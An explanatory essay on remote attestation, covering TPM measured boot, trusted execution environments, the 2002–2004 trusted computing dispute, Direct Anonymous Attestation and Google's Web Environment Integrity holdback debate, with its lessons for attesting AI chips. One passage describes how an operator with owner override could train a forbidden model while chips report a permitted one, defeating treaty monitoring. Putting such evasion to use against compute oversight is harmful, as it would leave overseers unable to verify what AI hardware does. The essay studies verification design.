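# What the disputes over browser and device attestation teach about attesting AI systems and compute

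## How remote attestation works and what it proves

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party a signed report of its hardware and the software it is running, so that the party can decide whether to trust it. A bank might refuse a transfer from a machine that fails the check, or a company might keep a laptop off its network. *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1*, a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets standards for much of the hardware involved, lists three things attestation should establish: that the device is authentic, has a known configuration, and runs known software without unauthorized changes.

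Companies have proposed building attestation into PCs, web browsers and phones, and critics have fought the proposals over who would gain control of people's machines. Some AI companies now use the same technology to show customers what software handles their data, and researchers and legislators want to use it to establish what AI chips compute and where the chips are located. How far the earlier objections apply to these uses depends a good deal on how attestation works.

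### One exchange, step by step

Attestation needs two cryptographic tools. A hash function turns any file into a short number, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same number. A digital signature lets the holder of a private key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Suppose a hospital keeps patient records on a server and wants to release them only to laptops running software it has approved. The laptop is the attested device, and the hospital is the relying party, which reads the laptop's attestation report and acts on it.

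The server first sends the laptop a random number, called a nonce, that it has never used before, such as 7291. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, calls this pattern challenge/response attestation. Without the nonce, a thief could record a good report on Monday and send it again on Friday from a laptop full of malware. A signed timestamp would also prevent this, but only on a device with a trustworthy clock, and Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that many secure hardware environments have no such clock.

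The laptop took its measurements earlier, while starting up. Computers start in stages. Built-in code loads the firmware, the firmware loads a small program called the bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and that hash is the measurement. A malicious bootloader cannot avoid being measured, because the firmware hashes it before it runs.

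In many PCs the measurements go into a register inside a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module or TPM. Software cannot simply write a value there. It can only "extend" the register: as Intel describes the rule, the chip joins the old value to the new hash, hashes the result and stores that. In symbols, with H for the hash function, m for the new measurement and ‖ for joining two numbers end to end:

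new value = H(old value ‖ m)

An example with two-digit numbers shows the effect. The "hash" is the remainder after division by 97, the register starts at 00, and the measurements of the firmware, bootloader and kernel are 42, 17 and 85.

| Stage | Joined number | Remainder, now in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (42) | 0042 | 42 |
| Bootloader (17) | 4217 | 46 |
| Kernel (85) | 4685 | 29 |

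The register ends at 29. Now let an attacker swap in a bootloader that measures 58. The second joined number becomes 4258, with remainder 87, and the third becomes 8785, with remainder 55. The kernel is still the honest one, but the final value is wrong and loading more honest software will not repair it. Extending is a one-way operation, so, as Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, explain, nobody can take a measurement back out. (Anyone could cheat the toy version with a pencil. A real register typically holds 256 bits, and there is no practical way to steer it to a chosen value.)

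The chip then signs the nonce and the register value together, 7291 and 29, with a private key that stays inside it. The laptop sends this signed report along with a certificate, in which the manufacturer states over its own signature that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Often there are several certificates in a row, each confirming the key that signed the next, and engineers call the row a certificate chain. The server makes four checks:

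1. The manufacturer's public key, which the hospital already has on file, must confirm the certificate. A key that someone made up at home fails here.
2. The key in the certificate must confirm the signature on the report. A report that someone altered on the way fails here.
3. The nonce in the report must be 7291. Monday's recording fails here.
4. The register value must be on the hospital's allowlist, its list of approved values. The laptop with the swapped bootloader sends 55 and fails here.

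If all four succeed, the hospital releases the records. Acting on the result is part of the design. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a checker does nothing for security if it only logs the reports where nobody looks at them. On the laptop itself, measured boot records software but lets it run. A separate feature, secure boot, blocks software that lacks an approved signature.

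An attacker could still answer the challenge with an approved program and then fetch the records with another. To prevent this, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, require the exchange to give both sides a shared secret, so that only the software that attested can continue the conversation.

### Where the trust comes from

In the example, the kernel's measurement is credible because the bootloader took it, and the bootloader's because the firmware took it. The chain ends at the root of trust, a hardware component with a built-in key. Nothing else measures this component, and every later signature depends on it. The Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) acknowledges that the root of trust cannot produce meaningful evidence about itself, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. The draft traces part of a machine's trustworthiness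 to design reviews, factory audits and physical security. Cryptography can extend confidence in the factory's work to a hospital, but only if that work justifies it.

The manufacturer typically burns a unique secret into each chip and uses it to certify the keys that sign reports. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the device's owner must be unable to extract or change those keys, since an owner who could would be able to forge reports. This restriction is unusual for something a person has bought. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web*, a blog post on Google's 2023 Web Environment Integrity proposal, defines "trusted" hardware as "not controlled by the user but rather by the manufacturer". The user may have no reason to trust the component that the website trusts.

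Anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle sign a valid report of any measurement without possessing the chip (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). A single leaked key can therefore do real damage (see "What happens when attestations are forged"). A key that is unique to a chip also identifies that chip. A variant called Direct Anonymous Attestation limits this identification by letting a device prove that it belongs to a large set of genuine devices without revealing which one it is.

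Measuring a whole laptop means approving everything on it, down to the drivers. With a trusted execution environment, or TEE, there is less to approve. A TEE is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates, so that not even the machine's operator is supposed to read or change what is inside. In a common design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using keys that no software can reach, so an administrator who inspects the memory finds only ciphertext. Intel's SGX protects a single application in this way. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a comparable mode with its own attestation chain.

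Attestation makes a TEE useful to a remote user because the signed report shows that the isolation is genuine and which program started inside it. Confidential computing businesses rent out TEEs so that customers can work on someone else's machine without exposing their data, and AI services that prove how they handle user data build on this. The isolation has limits even when it works as designed. Gloria Z notes that an onlooker can still see the pattern of memory accesses, and that a program inside the TEE can destroy all confidentiality by sending the data to another server.

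### Who does what

The hospital did several jobs at once. Birkholz and colleagues (RFC 9334) separate these jobs into roles, which one organisation may combine or several may divide among themselves.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | Plainer term | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | Attested device | The laptop |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware, often by certifying its key | Attestation authority | The chip's manufacturer |
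| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | Source of the allowlist | The maker of the approved software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a verdict | Attestation authority, where the relying party depends on its verdict | The hospital's server |
| Relying Party | Acts on the verdict | Relying party | The hospital |

"Attestation authority" covers two of these roles because they have the same practical effect. It means the party whose keys or verdict make the report believable, which is Google or Apple for a phone and Intel or Nvidia for a server. The word "attester" can confuse readers because RFC 9334 uses it for the device, while Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal used it for the authority.

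When a separate company acts as the verifier, the messages can take two routes. In the "passport" arrangement, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed verdict and shows that verdict to one relying party after another. In the "background check" arrangement, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The choice affects privacy because the second route can expose the detailed evidence to every relying party. Either way, the relying party needs to trust only the verifier and no longer has to keep up with each manufacturer's keys and formats, but this leaves many decisions to the verifier.

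### What a matching hash leaves open

If the hospital's four checks succeed, it has good evidence that a genuine chip recorded the approved software at start-up. The checks don't show whether that software is any good, since a program with a disastrous bug yields the same approved hash every time. Haldar and colleagues considered this the most critical flaw in the technique. A relying party wants assurance about how a program behaves, but attestation only identifies an executable file, so the party must take the vendor's word for the behavior.

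Updates make this worse because each combination of patches produces a different hash. If users can install any combination of ten optional patches, a program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. Twenty patches give more than a million, even before counting different orders of installation. Haldar and colleagues expected allowlists to be permanently out of date, and expected some users to delay security fixes to stay on the list. They proposed attesting a trusted virtual machine (a software layer, such as Java's, that runs other programs) and having it check properties of those programs, for instance that a program cannot open arbitrary network connections. They built a prototype and two small applications. But the relying party still had to identify the virtual machine, and everything beneath it, by hash.

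A less ambitious fix is to tie the hash to something people can examine, such as an audit or published code. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningless without such a link. A public log of every released version also helps, because it prevents an operator from releasing a malicious build and hiding it afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code. Published source code counts only if outsiders can compile it and get the same hash. Gloria Z reports that such fully reproducible builds are not yet the norm.

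A subtler weakness is that a new report can contain an old measurement. The nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the server sent its challenge. In the hospital example, the measurement dates from start-up, so an attacker who breaks into the running kernel an hour later can leave the register at 29. Similarly, if the measurement omits a configuration file or launch option that changes what the program does, two machines with identical hashes can behave quite differently. Attestation provides its strongest evidence about which code started on which genuine hardware, and weaker evidence about anything beyond that.

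### Three questions for every case

The same chip can sign the same report for very different purposes. In a public statement, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 2023), a committee that looks after the long-term design of the internet, accepted attestation for services that restrict access on purpose but warned against making it a barrier to services that are open to all. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group that promotes TEEs, objected that the harm comes from particular policies and not from the mechanism. This is partly right, because a company checking its own laptops harms nobody's freedom to choose a browser. But a key beyond the owner's reach makes it possible to enforce some policies that no owner would agree to, so the mechanism is not quite neutral. IAB's *Response to the Confidential Computing Consortium on Attestation and the Open Internet* (2024)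 acknowledged that attestation has many good uses and that the line between the safe and the risky ones was "not yet clearly defined". Three questions help considerably in drawing that line.

The party that uses attestation to check a device may or may not own it. A hospital can check its own laptops, and a customer can check a server rented from a more powerful cloud provider. The direction reverses when a manufacturer sells a device containing an AI model and uses attestation to keep the model secret from attackers, who may include the customer, as Birkholz and colleagues note.

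Three roles share the decision about what counts as acceptable. The manufacturer chooses which chips to certify, the verifier chooses which measurements to accept, and the relying party chooses what to do with the verdict. These roles can belong to three companies or one. An organisation can also keep the decision for itself. RFC 9334 describes owners who run their own endorser, which vouches only for devices they own.

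People who cannot or will not attest may get a slower route, such as an extra login step, or no access. The IAB wanted every open service to have a clear fallback for them. In its later reply, it gave the example of the basic servers that assign a computer its network address and look up website names. If those servers required attestation, some users could not get online.

### The four objections

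Critics of attestation in consumer devices have pressed four objections.

- Lock-in: if services accept reports from only a few vendors, people must use those vendors' products to take part. A newcomer then needs the approval of incumbents before customers can use what it makes.
- Exclusion of open implementations: anyone may modify and rebuild open-source software, but a modified build has a new hash that is on nobody's allowlist. Its users can lose access even if the software follows every published protocol.
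- Privacy: a report can reveal what hardware and software a person uses, and a key unique to one device can let separate services recognise the same visitor. An attestation authority that takes part in each check may also learn where that person goes online.
- Forgery: a report is worth no more than the secrecy of the signing keys and the strength of the hardware that holds them. Someone who extracts a key can sign false reports, and someone who owns one genuine device may be able to produce valid reports on behalf of many others.

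## The dispute over trusted computing in PCs, 2002 to 2004

The first large public fight over attestation concerned two plans to build it into ordinary PCs. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which later became the Trusted Computing Group, in 1999 to standardise the TPM chip. In June 2002 Microsoft made public its own project, Palladium, which would use a similar chip to add a protected area to Windows. Microsoft soon renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). Supporters called both projects "trusted computing", and most critics used the same term somewhat sarcastically.

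### What a remote party would have learned

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) Main Specification Version 1.1b* (2002) is the chip standard, and it calls the relying party the "challenger". The challenger receives the signed register values, a log describing each component that the PC measured, and a list of the values that a correctly working PC should produce. It then replays the log through the extend rule. If the result matches the signed value, the log is accurate, and the challenger learns which software the PC loaded and in what order, rather than just a yes or no.

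The chip can also "seal" data, encrypting it so that the chip will decrypt it only while the registers hold specified values. A diary sealed to one editor cannot be read if a virus alters the editor or copies the file to another PC.

Microsoft's design went further. *An Overview of Palladium*, a set of slides by the Microsoft software architect LaMacchia for an MIT seminar in October 2002, describes a small security kernel called the nexus. It would run beside Windows in memory that Windows could not read. A report would identify the nexus, the application and what the slides call client policy, such as whether the PC had a virus checker. Users could run any nexus and any program, but the report would reveal their choices to a server.

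The vendors said trusted computing was meant to counter malicious software. LaMacchia's "nightmare scenarios" include a virus that trades a random stock or posts someone's tax records to a newsgroup. IBM already sold PCs with such chips, and Safford (2002), writing for IBM in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM*, said the main goal was to protect users' private keys and encrypted files from attack by software. Neither goal obviously requires a PC to report on itself to a remote party. In the slides, LaMacchia lists four features (isolated memory, sealed storage, a secure path to keyboard and screen, and attestation) and states that the first three are the ones needed against malicious code. Attestation was meant to let remote parties believe facts about a machine.

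### Anderson's case against it

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought the purpose of trusted computing was to let PCs attest to distant parties. He argued in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies whose software it ran. He said the original motive was digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what buyers can do with music and films. A studio's server would send a film only to a PC that attested that it was running an approved player, and the player would not copy the film.

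Anderson expected software lock-in to matter more than the protection of films. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install a rival program, train its staff and convert its files. Five years later, it might hold protected documents from a thousand clients and need signed permission from each client to move the files. He drew on the economic result that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to rival products. Anything that makes switching harder therefore lets the company charge more.

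The FAQ also warned of remote censorship. To stop pirated songs from spreading, approved players would download blacklists and refuse or delete the listed files. Courts and governments could then add other material to the lists. Anderson imagined police starting with child abuse images, litigants following with libellous papers, and a dictator eventually erasing everything a dissident had ever written, including tax returns.

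Owners could switch the chip off, but then it would withhold the keys to their protected files, and programs that depended on it would work badly or not at all. Anderson compared this to moving from Windows to Linux, which gave people more freedom but less choice.

Safford, replying to an earlier version of the FAQ, found much of this imaginary. The chip only answered requests and could not stop a program from running. The specification contained no list of approved software and no blacklist of serial numbers. The chips were not built to resist an owner with laboratory equipment, and serious DRM would require that resistance. IBM had not recorded the public keys built into its chips, because no customer had asked it to, so nobody could certify to an outsider that an IBM chip was genuine.

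Safford was right about what the 2002 chip did, and Anderson's 2003 revision describes the chip as a passive component. The revision moves the approved list into Microsoft's nexus, which is hard to reconcile with LaMacchia's promise that the nexus would run any application. But the lock-in argument works without a central list. It requires only a seller with enough customers and a way for that seller's servers to recognise and reject rival software, which attestation provides.

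### Owner override

The most precise criticism came from Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003) accepted isolated memory, secure input and output, and sealed storage as real improvements. It also rejected the common belief that the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved programs. It objected to attestation that the owner cannot control, because such attestation does not distinguish between a virus that alters a PC's software and an owner who alters it on purpose.

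Before attestation, Schoen argued, websites could not reliably tell what software a visitor used, which protected the visitor. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, so customers set other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly shut out rival browsers, users got in the same way. Developers were able to create Samba, a free program that imitates a Windows file server, because they could study and copy Microsoft's protocol. With attestation, a Windows PC could require proof that it was talking to Microsoft's own server, which Samba could not provide.

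Vendors answered that nobody had to send a report. Schoen thought this economically naive, because a person who needs a service that requests a report will be under great pressure to send it.

The proposed remedy was owner override, which Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* had already raised in October 2002. Suppose a bank accepts only PCs whose register reads 29, the value its preferred browser produces. A customer uses a different browser, which leaves the register at 55. Under the TCPA design, the customer can send a true report of 55 or send nothing, and the bank refuses either way. With owner override, the customer enters the owner's password at the PC and instructs the chip to sign 29 along with the bank's nonce. The certificate, signature and nonce are all valid, so the bank lets the customer in.

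A virus could not do this, because the chip would accept the instruction only from an owner who was physically present. If malware altered the customer's favourite browser, the report would not match what the bank expected, and the bank would still notice. The customer would give up that protection only for the reports they chose to falsify. Schoen claimed that attestation would then reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge and conceal the ones the owner intended.

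Whether a use survives depends on whether the PC's owner has a reason to lie. The cases below are mostly Schoen's.

| Use of attestation | Owner of the PC | With owner override |
|---|---|---|
| A bank looks for viruses on a customer's PC | The customer, who wants them found | Works |
| A company checks the laptops it gives to staff | The company | Works |
| A website admits only one browser | The visitor | Fails |
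| A shop sells music only to players that block copying | The buyer | Fails |
| A game server keeps out modified, cheating clients | The player | Fails |
| A research project has volunteers' PCs do its calculations and wants honest results | The volunteer | Fails |

Schoen wanted override to defeat the browser and music checks, and conceded that it would also prevent the game and research uses. No PC of the time could support those uses, so Schoen reasoned that override took away nothing that anyone already had.

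Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a blog post, disputed that baseline. It argued that better data protection might make new services possible, so the fair comparison was between a world with those services and one without them. The post also compared override to fixing digital certificates by letting anyone forge them, and suggested that EFF might as well ask for attestation to be dropped. That suggestion goes too far, as the first two rows of the table show, but it is correct for any relying party that is worried about the owner.

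Another complaint was that Schoen had blamed the wrong feature. The legal scholar Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, pointed out that a company could give its own program a secret, have the chip seal it to that program, and serve only clients that knew the secret. This would lock out rivals without using attestation. Schoen's discussion of DRM partly answers this point. Somebody must first deliver the secret, and a server that cannot trust attestation cannot verify which program is receiving it. Bechtold allowed that there might be ways around the sealing, but doubted that an average user would manage them.

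Bechtold proposed instead to keep the reports truthful and regulate what recipients do with them. A company could reject software for being insecure, but it could not reject a competitor's software that was equally secure. AOL, for example, could not have used attestation to keep Yahoo's chat program off its network. Bechtold admitted that this rule has a weakness, because a company can usually find a security reason for what it wanted to do anyway. Bechtold did not claim to know whether it was better to rely on regulators to recognize such excuses or to let owners falsify the reports.

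Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group had so far resisted an owner override. In October 2004, EFF (2004) was still warning the group that people could easily abuse the chip's features.

### Hiding which chip signed

The companies did more about privacy. Each TPM has a unique key, the endorsement key, which identifies the PC that contains the chip. LaMacchia conceded in slides that Palladium's keys were "essentially equivalent to unique machine identifiers". On its page *Microsoft Palladium*, the privacy group EPIC likened them to the serial number in Intel's Pentium processors, which had caused an outcry a few years earlier.

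Giving every chip the same key would make the chips indistinguishable, but once someone extracted and published that key, nobody could tell a real chip from a fake. The first TCPA design instead used an intermediary called the Privacy CA (certification authority). The chip makes a fresh key pair and sends the public half to the Privacy CA, using the endorsement key to prove that the chip is genuine. The Privacy CA checks the endorsement key against its list of valid chips and certifies the fresh key. The chip then signs its report with the fresh key, and the website learns only that a genuine chip signed the report. A user can repeat this for every website or every visit.

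The Privacy CA, however, sees both keys. If it keeps records and shares them with websites, or if someone steals them, each new key can be traced to one PC. Safford noted that users could choose their own Privacy CA and use several. But Camenisch observed in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* that a Privacy CA would have to be online for every transaction and yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline, and that it was unclear who would want to run one.

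*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes how a chip can prove to a website that it is genuine without a middleman taking part in the transaction. The chip first picks a secret number f and sends it in a mathematically disguised form to an issuer, which checks that the chip is genuine and signs f without seeing it. The chip can then give any website a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a number and the issuer's signature on that number. The proof convinces the website that this is true without revealing the number or the signature. Every genuine chip can prove the same thing, so the website learns only that the visitor has one of these chips.

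That leaves the problem of stolen secrets. The chip must therefore also send a pseudonym N, calculated from f and a base number ζ:

N = ζ^f mod Γ

Here "mod Γ" means the remainder after division by a large fixed number Γ. For a small example, take f = 7 and Γ = 23. If a bank uses the base 2, it always sees the pseudonym 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. If a shop uses the base 3, it always sees 2, the remainder from 3⁷ = 2,187. With numbers of realistic size, the bank and the shop cannot work out that both pseudonyms came from the same chip. If a thief extracts f and publishes it, the bank calculates the pseudonym 13 and blocks it. A thief who keeps f private is harder to catch, though a pseudonym that appears far too often is a warning sign.

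The drawback is that a website that uses a fixed base recognises every return visit, which the Privacy CA design could avoid. If the base changes daily, the website can link only visits made on the same day. Camenisch suggested separating the two steps, so that a chip shows its pseudonym once to get an anonymous single-use certificate and uses the certificate later. This is similar to the tokens described in "Apple's Private Access Tokens and Mozilla's alternative".

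The Trusted Computing Group adopted Direct Anonymous Attestation in version 1.2 of the TPM. *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) later found a flaw that let even a passive eavesdropper break the original scheme's privacy, and repaired the scheme. Even the repaired scheme hides only the chip's identity. The attestation report still lists the PC's software, so a website can turn away Linux users without knowing who they are.

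### What became of it

Palladium faded before anyone could test Anderson's predictions on it. On May 5, 2004, Rooney (2004) reported that Microsoft executives had confirmed the end of NGSCB. Microsoft spent much of that day's hardware conference denying it, and a product manager called the project "alive and kicking", according to eWEEK's *Microsoft* (2004). Officials said they shelved it because partners would not rewrite their applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB*. A year later, in *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005), BetaNews expected the system to appear in a preview of the next Windows, code-named Longhorn. The finished product, Windows Vista, had no nexus but included BitLocker, which encrypts the disk and can seal the key to the TPM's registers. Customers therefore received largely a feature that Schoen had approved of.

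The chip spread much more widely than the software. Smyth and colleagues cite one estimate that manufacturers had put TPM 1.2 into more than 500 million computers, and another that owners had switched on only 5% of the chips. Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires the newer TPM 2.0, so the chip is now standard on new Windows PCs.

Games are now the clearest case of consumer software that requires trusted computing. Riot Games requires TPM 2.0 and secure boot for *Valorant* on Windows 11. Activision required both for *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* in 2025 and added remote attestation through Microsoft's servers, because a cheating program can fake a check that runs only on the player's PC. Preventing cheating is one of the uses Schoen was willing to give up. Many honest players presumably welcome these checks, although players who run Linux may be unable to play.

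### When the inspected party owns the machine

Schoen acknowledged that owner override rules out trusting a remote computer while distrusting its owner. Some proposals for AI depend on doing that. Suppose two countries agree to limit the training of large AI models, and each country's inspectors rely on reports from the chips in the other's data centers (see "Proposals to attest what AI chips compute"). The operator of a data center is physically present and holds the owner's password. With override, the operator could train a forbidden model and have the chips sign the values for a permitted one, so inspectors could not accept the chips' reports.

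Removing override brings back the situation Schoen objected to, in which a chip's reports can be used against its owner and someone else decides which reports are acceptable. Bechtold's approach is still available, since a treaty could require true reports and restrict what inspectors may do with them. This would require someone who can tell a genuine security concern from a pretext, which may be harder between rival governments than it was between AOL and Yahoo.

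## Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal of 2023

In April 2023, four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would let websites request an attestation of the device on which a visitor's browser runs (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023, *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*). Microsoft had needed new hardware for Palladium, but by 2023 most phones already contained suitable hardware, and Google controlled both Android and Chrome, the most widely used browser. Google dropped the proposal after six months of argument, much of it about whether sites would turn away visitors whose devices could not be attested.

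### How a website would have checked a visitor

Suppose a shop sells concert tickets online and wants to know whether an order comes from a genuine phone.

1. The shop's server writes a short description of the order, including an unpredictable session number, and sends it to the page in the customer's browser. The engineers called this description a "content binding".
2. The page hands the description to the browser, which joins it to the shop's domain name, hashes the result and sends the hash to the attestation authority. On Android this would probably be Google Play.
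3. The authority decides whether it considers the device trustworthy, and signs a token containing its verdict and the hash.
4. The page passes the token to the shop's server. The server checks the signature with the authority's public key, calculates the hash for itself and compares the two.

The content binding serves the same purpose as the nonce in the hospital example. It also ties the token to one order, so a thief who intercepts the token cannot use it to order something else. The authority receives only a hash, so it does not learn the shop's name. The shop never sees a measurement, so it would have had to rely on Google's judgment of the phone, whereas the hospital kept its own list of approved software.

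The engineers had settled only part of what the token would hold.

| Status | Item |
|---|---|
| Included | The authority's name, such as "Google Play" |
| Included | A verdict on whether the device is trustworthy |
| Undecided | How detailed the verdict should be |
| Undecided | The browser's identity, such as org.mozilla.firefox |
| Undecided | A signal that lets sites apply a rate limit to each physical device |
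| Ruled out | A unique device ID that sites could read |

Every item in a token was to be "low-entropy", with too few possible values to single anyone out. A trust score of low, medium or high carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits. Wiser and colleagues also wanted browsers to keep the tokens for different sites separate, so that two sites could not recognise the same visitor by comparing tokens. They decided against Apple's Private Access Tokens, which conceal more, because sites using them could not tell the authority about its mistakes.

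### What Google wanted it for

Sites already try to detect bots by fingerprinting, which means collecting details such as screen size and installed fonts that together nearly identify a browser. This works because a bot can report any values it likes, but its operator does not know what mix of values real visitors produce, Per Bjorke of Google's ad fraud team said at a standards meeting in September 2023, according to the minutes (W3C, *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting*, 2023). Fingerprinting also lets sites track people without their consent, and browsers were starting to remove the details it depends on. WEI was supposed to give sites a replacement that revealed less about visitors.

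Wiser and colleagues listed seven problems that sites could use attestation to detect: fake engagement on social media, bots viewing advertisements, phishing by malicious apps, mass hijacking or creation of accounts, large-scale cheating in web games, compromised devices and password guessing. One of their four goals was to "continue to allow web browsers to browse the Web without attestation."

The token itself would not have secured that goal, because a site could refuse anyone without one. The engineers acknowledged the danger and wanted to make each authority offer the same terms to any browser that met some baseline requirements. A site could still reject whole operating systems, and browsers too if the token named them.

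Yoav Weiss, who helps approve new features for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, considered the browser's name the riskiest item. Other browsers built on Chromium often have to identify themselves as Chrome for sites to work properly, a disguise similar to the one Schoen had defended for bank customers in 2003. A signed name would reveal which browser was really in use. The engineers suggested an alternative in which the authority would tell sites which browsers it recommended. A new browser would then have to persuade a few authorities instead of every website, which would be less work but would give those authorities a veto.

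### The holdback

The main safeguard under discussion was a holdback, in which the platform would behave as if the device did not support WEI for a small percentage of client-site pairs. A site that refused visitors without tokens would therefore turn away some people whose devices did support WEI. The engineers hoped that sites would then use tokens to study their traffic and spare some visitors extra checks, rather than as a condition of entry.

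Fixing the holdback for each pair of phone and site prevents a site from getting around it by asking again. If the platform chose at random on every request, a site facing a 10% holdback could ask three times and miss only one genuine phone in a thousand. A phone held back from one site may still attest to others.

The explainer gave no percentage for the holdback. Ben Wiser, its first author, later suggested "say 5% or 10%" in a GitHub reply reproduced in the post *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*. Critics argued that sites would tolerate a small holdback and that a large one would make the signal useless.

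An invented example helps to test this. A site has a million human visitors a month, each worth 10 cents to it. Of these visitors, 900,000 use devices that can attest, and 100,000 use Linux, old phones or something else that cannot. The site also gets 200,000 visits from bots, which cannot attest. The table shows what happens if the site blocks every visitor without a token.

| Holdback | People with a token | People blocked | Revenue lost | Bots among visits without a token |
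|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | 67% |
| 5% | 855,000 | 145,000 | $14,500 | 58% |
| 10% | 810,000 | 190,000 | $19,000 | 51% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 550,000 | $55,000 | 27% |

Whether a site profits from blocking depends on how much each bot visit costs it. At 6 cents a visit, blocking saves $12,000. The site gains a net $2,000 without a holdback but loses $2,500 with a 5% holdback, so the holdback removes the financial incentive to block. At 12 cents a visit, blocking saves $24,000, and the site still comes out $5,000 ahead with a 10% holdback. The platform would have to withhold tokens from nearly 16% of capable visitors to make blocking unprofitable.

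In general, a site gains by blocking when

B > V × [(1 − a) + a × h]

where B is what the bots cost, V is the total value of the human visitors, a is the share of them whose devices can attest, and h is the holdback. The holdback adds the last term. It therefore does most of its work when almost everyone can attest. Suppose a rises from 90% to 99%. Without a holdback, shutting out the remaining 1% costs the site only $1,000, and few sites with a bot problem would hesitate. A 10% holdback raises the cost to $10,900. Linux users would in effect be sheltering behind a much larger crowd of Android users.

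EFF's *WEI?* predicted that many sites would accept the loss anyway. The article also described a way around the holdback, in which sites tell visitors to reset their browser data until they get a token. The engineers wanted users to be able to reset the state behind their tokens. If each reset also repeated the random selection for a 10% holdback, nine out of ten held-back Android users would get in after one reset, while Linux users would never get a token however often they reset. The site would lose only slightly more visitors than it would without a holdback.

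A site could also make visitors without tokens solve a puzzle or log in. If only a fifth of the affected people leave, the cost with a 10% holdback falls from $19,000 to $3,800. If each bot costs the site 6 cents and the puzzle stops half of them, it saves $6,000, so the site gains. The engineers considered smoother treatment for attested visitors a proper use of WEI. People with unusual devices could still use the site, but they would have to solve the puzzle or log in.

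### Whether a large holdback ruins the signal

Google's engineers partly agreed with the critics about holdbacks, in which the platform would sometimes withhold a token. Wiser (2023), in *Intent to Prototype*, proposed starting WEI on Android, and the announcement opened a long public discussion among Chromium developers. In a follow-up that May, Wiser warned that bad actors could hide among the people whose tokens were withheld, because a site would have to treat a bot that refused to attest the same way. Anti-fraud companies had already told Google that holdbacks would make WEI less valuable to them. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team and urged it to "retract this proposal", thought holdbacks would cancel even the marginal benefit of WEI without effectively stopping sites from locking people out.

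In the example, a 10% holdback makes a visitor without a token about as likely to be a person as a bot, so a missing token is a poor reason to refuse anyone. The holdback was meant to discourage such refusals. But 810,000 people can still use tokens to skip the puzzle, compared with 900,000 without a holdback, so the site keeps nine tenths of that benefit.

A large holdback would not make the signal useless, especially for measurement. Suppose that 80% of the clicks from one advertising campaign would carry tokens, but only 15% of those from another. A 50% holdback would reduce these shares to 40% and 7.5%, and the second campaign would look just as suspicious. Justin Schuh, commenting in the same discussion as an independent observer, argued that fraud on the web happens at such a scale that a conservative sample should be enough to detect new patterns. On that view, most visitors would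 never need to attest.

A holdback prevents a site from judging each visitor with certainty, which some of WEI's intended customers wanted to do. Wiser and colleagues admitted that they had identified "a number of critical use cases" that needed a deterministic answer, meaning one that is there every time. Sites relied on fingerprinting for those uses and would have had to continue under a holdback, so the measure meant to keep the web open would have reduced WEI's privacy benefit. The engineers asked the public for other ideas that would meet both goals.

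Rick Byers, who like Weiss had a say in approving Chromium features, doubted that a deterministic answer was possible. An attacker could have a machine read the monitor of a fully attested computer and operate its keyboard and mouse. Byers suggested that Chromium make the size of the holdback adjustable, start with a large one, and shrink it as long as there was evidence of value and none of harm.

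Byers also replied that every argument against holdbacks applied equally to people using any browser without WEI, such as a new browser or one they had built from source. Bots can hide among those people too, and a missing token becomes better evidence of a bot only as such people become rarer. Wiser conceded that Byers's point might be what ultimately led the team to adopt holdbacks.

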